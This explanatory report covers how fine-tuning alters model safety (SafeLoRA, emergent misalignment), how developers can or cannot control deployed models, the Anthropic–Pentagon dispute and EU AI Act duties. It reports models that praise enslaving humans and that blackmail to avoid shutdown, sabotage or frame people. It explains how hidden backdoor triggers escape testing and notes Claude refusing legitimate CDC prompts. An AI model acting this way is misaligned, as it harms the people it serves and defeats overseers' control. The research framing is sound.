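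1. Subtract the weights before alignment training from the weights after it. The difference, V, shows how alignment training moved this matrix.
2. Project the adapter's change, Δ, onto the directions in V. The result, Δ′, is the part of the change that lies in those directions.
3. Measure how similar Δ and Δ′ are, for instance by the cosine of the angle between them, (Δ · Δ′) / (‖Δ‖ ‖Δ′‖).
4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace Δ with Δ′. Otherwise keep Δ.

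Suppose a change consists of two numbers, Δ = (3, 4), and alignment training moved only the first. Then Δ′ = (3, 0), and the cosine between Δ and Δ′ is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, the cosine is below it, so SafeLoRA keeps the 3 and discards the 4. This makes the model safer if the 4 was weakening refusals, but worse at science if the 4 also helped it solve science problems.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found several outcomes. This table compares the most accurate version of each model with and without SafeLoRA:

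| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harm, original model | Harm, LoRA | Harm, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4% | 47.4% | 9.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 68.5% | 67.8% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, maths | 72.8% | 79.1% | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

On maths, Llama-3.1-8B lost less than a point of accuracy, and its harm rate fell by more than half. Choosing its safest version instead of its most accurate one would have cut the harm rate to 2.5% but lowered accuracy to 49.7%, only about four points above the model before fine-tuning. Qwen-3-4B improved on both measures, while Qwen-3-8B got worse on both. Using SafeLoRA therefore does not guarantee that a particular model will be safer or more accurate, so the shop's software firm would have to test the result.

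SafeLoRA also reduced the problem of one-word answers. On multiple-choice questions, it cut Qwen-3-4B's harm rate from 48.7% to 5.8% and lowered accuracy by only one point. Much of that improvement probably came from restoring ordinary sentences, which the judge could read correctly.

### Bad answers to harmless questions

A model that has lost its refusals becomes dangerous when someone asks it for something harmful. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a different problem, in which the user asks for nothing harmful. Their paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks...*, was published in Nature and extends work they first released in February 2025.

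Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, and neither the request nor the answer mentioned security. As intended, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But its answers on subjects unrelated to programming also changed. It wrote that AI should enslave humans when asked for its philosophical thoughts, and it gave dangerous advice to a user who said they were bored.

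Betley and colleagues asked the model eight harmless questions many times, including what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer for harm, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. The tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, against 0% for the original. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. They selected the eight questions themselves, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave with ordinary users.

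Three control experiments narrowed down the cause:

| Training data | Possible cause it tests | Similar broad misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Any training on code | No |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Loss of refusals | No |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching | The code itself | No |

The last control is the most informative because it used identical answers and changed only the context. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers appear to express. An assistant that hides a flaw in a program for an unsuspecting user appears malicious, whereas one that writes the same code for a security class is being helpful. Training on the hidden flaws may therefore make malicious behaviour more likely in general.

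A control experiment shows that emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals are separate effects. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious, while the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests. A firm that tested only refusals could therefore fail to detect a misaligned model.

### Formats, doses and small adapters

Tuned models misbehaved more often when questions closely resembled their training data. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of computer code, the GPT-4o model tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers to the same eight questions. Some models that had seemed unaffected also gave misaligned answers in this format. The team separately trained GPT-4o on sequences of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and it gave the most misaligned answers to questions phrased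 like the number exercises.

Testing a fine-tuned model with plain questions could therefore miss the problem. The software firm should also ask its test questions in the same format as the shop's chats, with the same system prompt and kind of customer message.

Datasets other than insecure code also cause the effect. Betley and colleagues summarise later work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Another study found the effect with bad advice on car maintenance, among other subjects. The nearest equivalent for the shoe shop would be chats in which staff knowingly misled customers about their right to a refund, although none of these studies tested customer service chats.

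Two findings suggest that an accident of this kind is less likely. When researchers mixed insecure code with harmless examples, the model became misaligned only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. Most of the datasets were also generated at least partly by other language models. In one test with incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared but was strongly associated with incoherence, so a firm would be more likely to notice it.

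Even a very small change to a model's weights can cause emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible rank, is enough. They also found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. Limiting an adapter's size therefore does not prevent it from changing a model's behaviour widely.

Stopping the training early is not a simple remedy either. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen coding model every ten training steps. Before step 40, its code had already begun to differ from that of a model trained on secure code. The difference in misalignment became visible at step 40. Both the insecure coding and the misalignment then kept increasing, so there was no obvious point at which the model had learned the task without also becoming misaligned.

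### A new character or a lost one

Nobody has fully explained emergent misalignment. One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on malicious answers strengthens a bad one. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), which Betley and colleagues cite in support, split a model's internal activity into separate patterns. Training on insecure code strengthened a pattern that the paper calls a "toxic persona", and that pattern was then active on questions unrelated to code. Other teams have found directions in a model's internal activity that they can strengthen or suppress to increase or reduce misalignment.

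Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues instead that fine-tuning wears away the developer's alignment training, so the model returns to older behaviour from pre-training rather than learning anything new. Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-weight Qwen programming model: one before alignment training, one after it, and one further tuned on insecure code. The aligned version assigned a low probability to a harmful answer from the earlier experiments. The other two assigned it a much higher probability, with similar patterns from token to token. After the words "I wish I could", the aligned version favoured "help", while likely continuations in the other two included "control" and "erase".

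Giordani also compared how two sets of training examples would update a model. Both sets contained the same insecure code, but in one the user had asked for the code to use in teaching. The updates pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, which fits the idea that the apparent intent of an answer affects what the model learns from it.

The opposition may be weaker than it looks, because Giordani subtracted the average update before comparing the updates. For example, the updates (10, 1) and (10, −1) point almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. If Giordani averaged over both datasets, the method shows that the updates differ, but not that they pull the model in opposite directions overall.

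Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model before its alignment training, and their result is hard to explain by erosion alone. The model answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web program. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike the same model trained on secure code. It had no alignment training to lose, so the insecure code must have added something. The researchers caution that within a program it is sometimes unclear whether an answer is misaligned or just more insecure code. Erosion also doesn't explain why tuned models typically still refuse harmful requests, since refusal is one of the main things alignment training teaches.

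Both processes could contribute. If pre-training supplies the malicious characters and alignment training makes a helpful one dominant, fine-tuning on insecure code could strengthen the malicious characters and weaken the helpful one. The similar probabilities that Giordani found would also fit that account.

### Doubts about how robust the effect is

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether emergent misalignment can be undone and brought back. The researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights on risky answers to 6,000 questions about money, then on sound answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. At regular intervals, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight questions from the earlier experiments.

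Misalignment appeared as expected with both a rank-1 and a rank-32 adapter. Training on just 40 sound answers then removed most of it, and a second round of training on risky advice did not bring it back. A firm might have concluded that a small amount of training could correct a misaligned model and permanently protect it from becoming misaligned again.

The researchers then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. This casts some doubt on earlier reports that a few harmless examples greatly reduce misalignment, unless those experiments also used answers of similar length.

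Rao and colleagues also checked a supposed warning sign. Turner and colleagues had observed that a small adapter's weights suddenly change direction during training, around when misalignment appears. Rao's team saw this turn in the first round but not in the later ones, even though the model's behaviour was changing. Watching the adapter's weights therefore can't replace testing the model's answers. The experiments reproduced the basic effect, but they weaken the claims about how suddenly it appears and how easily it goes away. They cover one model and mainly one dataset.

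### Training that improves more than it targets

Side effects can also be good. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a problem in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, a model worked as an agent with a goal and had an unethical way to pursue it. In one test, the model learned from company emails that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models then threatened blackmail.

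The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The team generated thousands of them and kept only responses in which the model behaved well. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 then misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
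| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone did little. The model improved much more when the responses also explained why one action was better than another. The smallest dataset worked as well as the largest, although it looked least like the test. In that dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, with no tools and no threat to itself. The model trained on it also did best on the main measure of an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour.

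Training on cases like the test also lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. The test had lost much of its value as a warning. The shoe shop's test questions could lose their value in the same way if its software firm trained the assistant on them.

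Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should behave) and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In further tests on a smaller model, the improvement persisted after later reinforcement learning. The team's explanation, which resembles Giordani's account of erosion, is that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model reverts to what it learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

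OpenAI got less encouraging results with a similar idea. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before post-training. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but this effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference which kind of documents the model had read. OpenAI calls these results early, and its model, documents and tests differed from Anthropic's.

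Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic write that their methods may become less effective as models grow more capable, although they have seen no sign of this yet. They add that other organisations may find that details matter in ways the team has not documented.

Details of the data may explain some of the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's results. To produce the advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft each response and then rewrite it to fit the constitution more closely. When they skipped the rewriting, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%. A team that stopped at the first draft would have had nearly the same dataset, but could reasonably have concluded that training on advice does not carry over.

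## What a developer can see, change or stop after handing over a model

A firm can change a model's answers without asking the developer, by tuning the model or connecting it to new documents. Whether the developer notices the change and can do anything about it depends mostly on whose computers run the model and who has a copy of its weights.

The shoe shop could get its model in several ways. With hosted access, the shop's software sends each question to a model on the developer's computers. If the shop also tunes the model on the developer's platform, the developer trains a version on the shop's data and runs it there. A customer with secrets to protect may instead get closed weights, which the developer doesn't publish, and run them inside a network the developer can't reach. Or the shop could download open weights and run them itself.

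| Arrangement | Can the developer see use? | Can it alter the model? | Can it test the modified system? | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes, unless it has agreed not to keep or read the requests | Yes, by replacing the weights or adding filters | In part: it has the model but not the shop's documents, tools and software | Yes, by closing the account or retiring the model |
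| Tuning on the developer's platform | Yes, including the training data | Yes | In part: it has the tuned weights but not the rest of the product | Yes, and a tuned model can disappear along with its base model |
| Closed weights in an isolated network | No, unless the customer tells it | No, it can only offer a new model | Only before delivery; after that, the customer does the testing | No, it can only end the contract and stop supplying new models |
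| Open weights | No | No, it can only publish a new version | Only if the modifier shares the result | No, because other people keep their copies |

The table covers what a developer is able to do, which can differ from its duties under statute.

### A teddy bear on a hosted model

Under hosted access, a developer can stop a product by closing one account. OpenAI did this in November 2025 to FoloToy, the maker of Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o. Testers from PIRG, a US consumer group, had found that the bear would explain where to find knives and how to light matches, and would discuss sexual practices in detail. After PIRG published the findings, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its usage policies, which forbid endangering or sexualising minors. FoloToy took its toys off sale and began a safety review.

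A suspension like this can affect toys that families have already bought, because each answer comes from the developer's computers. The maker of an ordinary toy with a dangerous part would have to persuade every owner to return the toy.

But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had reported the problem, although the bear's conversations ran through OpenAI's model. A developer with many customers has to rely on automated monitoring, which can't easily distinguish an adult's question about matches from a four-year-old's. The suspension was also brief, and within weeks Kumma was on sale again, reportedly with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models. Even a permanent ban would have stopped only the use of OpenAI's models, since a toy maker can connect its product to another developer's.

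Developers also cut off users for political and security reasons. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by ending access for firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

### OpenAI's tuning service

A customer who tunes a model on OpenAI's platform uploads examples and gets back a name that its software uses to send requests to the tuned model. OpenAI keeps the weights, so it can check the work before and after training.

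When OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it said it would screen the training examples with its moderation filter and a second filter based on GPT-4. It later began testing the finished model too. OpenAI's documentation lists 13 categories of harm, including hate, propaganda and instructions for self-harm, each with its own pass mark. If too many of the model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed.

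The second check, a test of the finished model, matters because ordinary training data, like the sets that Qi and colleagues used, can weaken refusals even though it contains no harmful text for a filter to reject. The test could catch weakened refusals. It is less likely to catch emergent misalignment, because the misaligned GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues trained through OpenAI's own service typically still refused explicit harmful requests.

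OpenAI also can't test the complete product in advance. It has the tuned weights, W + Δ, but it sees the shop's instructions and documents only when requests arrive.

OpenAI is now closing this service to customers in stages:

- Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never tuned a model have been unable to start.
- Since 2 July 2026, only those that had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days have been able to create new ones.
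- From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new tuning job through the self-serve platform.

Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI shuts down the base models they came from. It will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last day for new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI announced this on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. Its stated minimum notice is six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, with exceptions for safety and legal compliance. In some cases, a customer can keep a model running past its shutdown date by arranging dedicated computers.

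If the shoe shop had tuned GPT-4.1, it would still have its old chats in January but not the Δ that OpenAI computed from them. Δ would be of little use anyway, because it only works when added to the weights of GPT-4.1. The shop would have to move to another model and test everything again, perhaps with retrieval and a longer system prompt instead of tuning. A company that had downloaded an open model and trained its own adapter would not face this deadline.

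### Weights that anyone can download

The developer of an open model often learns of a modified version only when the modifier announces it. It can take down its own download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. DeepSeek, for example, had no technical way to stop Perplexity from training away R1's censorship, and the model's licence allowed modification.

Other open models come with restrictions on use. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model. Meta said any such use was unauthorised. In theory it could have sued over the breach, but the researchers had no account that Meta could close.

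### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

When a closed model runs in an isolated network, only chosen customers get it, under a contract, but once they have it the developer can do little more than the publisher of an open model. The fullest public record of this arrangement comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

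Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to behave well, runs safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes users accept a usage policy. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used separate models called Claude Gov, supplied through Anthropic's partners. The safeguards on these models are much more limited. A program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't affect the model's behaviour.

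The usage policy was also looser. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin calls this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei argued that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, and that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human.

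On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

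### The fear of tampering

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also cited possible hidden back doors and "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

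Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in a sworn declaration that "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" (AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*). The company's staff can't log into a military system or read military users' prompts. In April, Anthropic repeated to a federal appeals court that it had no visibility or control after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

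The government offered no evidence against this account. As Judge Lin describes it, a deployed Claude model is static. The weights W are a file on computers that Anthropic can't reach, so the model can't drift on its own or receive the small corrections that ordinary software does. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon has to approve and install it. The deployed model's answers can still change if the Pentagon or its contractors change the context or the surrounding software.

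The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, Michael discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that the Pentagon's "true concern" was not real-time access, and that the threat was a poisoned new version.

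Ramasamy said updates also needed approval from the cloud company that ran the computers. The Pentagon told the court it was working with such companies to ensure that Anthropic's leaders "cannot make unilateral changes". A customer worried about a developer's access can therefore address part of the problem through the company that runs the computers.

### What testing first can catch

Before the Pentagon uses a new Claude model, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test it. They send the model prompts that resemble its intended work, then compare the answers with a baseline and with what people would say. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback. Lin noted that the government had produced no evidence that such testing would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic.

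Others doubted that testing could settle the matter. In a July hearing, government lawyers said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware (Huamani 2026, in *Judge*). Two appeals judges had made similar remarks in May. Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

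A simple calculation shows where testing is weak. Suppose a fraction f of all prompts would trigger some bad behaviour, and testers try n prompts chosen independently. The probability that they miss it completely is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour and the testers try 5,000, they have a 61% chance of never seeing it. This may be tolerable for an accidental fault, because if the test prompts resemble real ones, a behaviour that is rare in testing will also be rare in use.

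Sabotage is different, because a saboteur can choose the trigger. If the model misbehaved only when a prompt contained the name of a certain town, it could almost never misbehave in testing but almost always do so during an operation there. Testing can show that a new model is generally sound, but it can't rule out a well-hidden trigger.

The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left trust in Anthropic as the only difference. The Pentagon could avoid a suspicious update by keeping the version it had already tested.

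### Two statutes, two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August 2026. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic didn't fit the statute Hegseth had used. That law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system or secretly add unwanted functions, and an openly stated contract term is not sabotage or a secret addition.

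Lin found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Later in the spring, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in sensitive work. The ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and nobody disputed that it could choose another supplier.

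Four weeks later Anthropic lost a parallel case. The government had also acted under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to such actions go to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The court held that Hegseth had stayed within the statute and the Constitution, according to a summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

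The two rulings can both stand because the statutes define risk differently. *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, a Chinese news report by 杨, explains that the statute in the Washington case has a broader definition, which doesn't require a bad motive. A government customer can therefore lawfully exclude a developer as a security risk even if the developer has no access to the deployed model and nobody has shown that the developer intends harm.

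Both cases may continue. Lin's order remained in force after the September decision. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case and had received no answer by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

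### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic. In an account published on 28 February 2026, it named three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two closely match Anthropic's prohibitions, but OpenAI proposed to secure them differently.

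OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, with safeguards that it runs and updates itself, and would not install them on devices such as drones. Its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers would stay involved. OpenAI said this arrangement would let it check for itself whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits. It was describing something close to hosted access in the table above, while Anthropic had handed over a model and could no longer see how it was used.

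OpenAI's published contract wording was more permissive than Anthropic's. It allows all lawful purposes, and it bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

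Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press and later became part of the court record. He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost its government business, and OpenAI had just as much reason to present its deal favourably. Outsiders can't check either description, because the work is classified and OpenAI published only extracts from the contract.

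Running a model in the cloud doesn't guarantee that OpenAI keeps control of it. Claude Gov also ran on a cloud company's computers, and Anthropic still couldn't see the prompts. OpenAI's arrangement gives it real control only if its safeguards can block a request on the classified system and its staff are allowed to see enough to recognise a violation.

### Behaviour that stays in the weights

A developer's training still affects every answer a model gives after the developer can no longer see or reach it. A model trained to refuse certain requests will usually refuse them on an isolated network too. These refusals can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude instead of a government version and found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix that. On an isolated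 network, a fault in the weights would remain until the customer installed a new model.

Training can't make a model follow a rule that depends on facts the model doesn't have. Suppose an agency sends ten million requests, each for a summary of one person's purchases and journeys. Any one request could be part of a lawful investigation, and the model normally processes each without access to the others. Amodei objects to mass surveillance because AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life. Someone who could see all the requests together might recognise mass surveillance, but Anthropic couldn't see them together.

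Changing a model's weights can also undo its trained behaviour. Anyone able to fine-tune a model can weaken its refusals, even with mostly harmless data. A customer that holds closed weights may lack the tools or the contractual right to fine-tune them, while fine-tuning open weights takes only some data and a rented computer.

### What contract terms can do

A contract can forbid uses that a model cannot recognise. For example, it can ban all mass surveillance, even when each request looks innocent. It can also give the developer the right to end the agreement or sue, and it influences customers who intend to keep their word. The Pentagon would have had little reason to spend months trying to remove Anthropic's two restrictions if it had felt free to ignore them.

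But a developer has to learn of a breach before it can act on one. On an isolated network, it has to ask people whether the customer is keeping to the terms, and the customer may hold the question against it. The court record includes an example. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael's memo still listed the question among the reasons for considering Anthropic hostile.

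Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He was referring to a meeting in December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a red line. Such a rule would have been legally binding, but nothing technical would have stopped an officer from using the model without calling. In March Anthropic offered to state in the contract that it had no right to veto lawful military decisions.

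Terms also depend on bargaining power. A toy maker has to accept OpenAI's usage policies as they are, whereas the Pentagon can demand changes and turn to a competitor if it doesn't get them. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. An open-weight licence can contain the same prohibitions as a contract, but the developer may not know who has downloaded the model.

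### Whether to supply the next version

A developer can also withhold a new model, even if it cannot see how the customer uses the old one. This denies the customer new abilities and puts more pressure on them over time, because a model that was among the best when installed will fall behind its successors and keep any flaws it has.

Refusing an update, though, doesn't disable a model the developer has already handed over. If Anthropic had decided in February to supply nothing more, the Claude models already on the Pentagon's systems would have kept working. Amodei instead offered to keep the models available for as long as necessary and to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

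The customer can also decline an update it distrusts and keep the version it knows. This protects it against a poisoned update, but improvements, including corrections to unsafe behaviour, may never reach the people using the model. A developer that finds a serious fault can warn the customer and deliver a better version but can't install it.

A government may be able to force a developer to supply a model. Hegseth's order of 27 February required Anthropic to continue its service for up to six months while the Pentagon replaced it. The government also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without its two restrictions. It never carried out that threat, so no court has decided whether the Act could make a developer hand over a model on terms it had rejected.

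## When a modifier takes on a provider's legal duties

A developer can't document or test changes to its model that it never sees, so lawmakers have to decide whether the modifier should do so instead. The EU's AI Act has one rule for models, which depends mainly on how much computing power the modifier used, and another for complete products, which depends mainly on what the product is for.

### The one-third rule

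Under the AI Act, a model's provider is a company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. A model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks is a general-purpose AI model. Its provider must write technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act recognises that fine-tuning can create a new model, but it doesn't say when the modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a difference is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power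 used to train the original model.

The Commission measures computing power in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Many developers keep their total secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the total and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies:

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model | a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |
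| General-purpose model with systemic risk | a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |

Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data typically takes about 10²³ floating-point operations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced and so poses systemic risk, meaning that it could do large-scale harm, for example to public health or security.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data the modifier used. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The guidelines do not limit these extra duties to the modification.

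The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the law firm Cooley confirms that amendments in summer 2026 didn't delay them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

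### The arithmetic for a typical tuning job

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. Suppose the shoe shop's software firm tunes a model with 32 billion weights on 6,000 examples, the number that Betley and colleagues used in their insecure-code experiments. If an example has 400 tokens and the model goes through the data once, then

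D = 6,000 × 400 = 2.4 million tokens

C ≈ 6 × 32 billion × 2.4 million ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

The lower fixed threshold is about 70,000 times the size of this job. Even if each example had 4,000 tokens, the job would still be 7,000 times too small. To reach the threshold with this model, the firm would need about 174 billion tokens, or more than 430 million customer chats.

If the developer has published how many tokens it trained on, the comparison is even simpler. The number of weights is the same on both sides, so it cancels out:

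6 × P × D(modification) > ⅓ × 6 × P × D(original)

D(modification) > ⅓ × D(original)

One model in the European Commission's examples was trained on 18 trillion tokens. To take on a provider's legal duties, anyone modifying it would need to train it on more than 6 trillion tokens, or 2.5 million times as many as the software firm used.

Retrieved documents, system prompts and tools involve no training, so D and C are both zero. The shop could replace every document and give the assistant access to its bank account without using any training compute.

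The guidelines also specify which computation a modifier must count. For most models, only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights counts. For models with systemic risk, a modifier must also include the computation used to generate private training examples, even those it discards. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety tests and the training of a larger model whose answers the smaller one learns to imitate.

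A customer who tunes a model on the developer's own platform may not count as the modifier in this sense. The Commission decides case by case, and an important factor may be who controls the weights. On a service like OpenAI's, the developer controls them.

### Responsibility below the threshold

The guidelines do not specify who must keep a model's documentation accurate after a smaller change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by a law firm, interprets them as implying that the original provider remains responsible, unless perhaps the modifier markets the model under its own name. But under the guidelines, a provider's continuing duties cover later development by the provider or on its behalf, and "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies the model. If the original provider's duties therefore exclude changes made by others, possibly nobody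 has to document a smaller change.

Even if Orrick is right, the original provider may be unable to do the job, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell it what they have changed. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require modifiers to disclose their changes, and to secure rights to audit them and recover costs or fines. This could work for a closed model with a few known customers. But the developer of an open model doesn't know who its modifiers are, and if it restricts modification, it may lose the Act's exemption from documentation duties for free and open-source models. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights.

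It is also unclear whether several small modifications count together toward the threshold. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total, although jobs as small as the software firm's would rarely reach it even combined.

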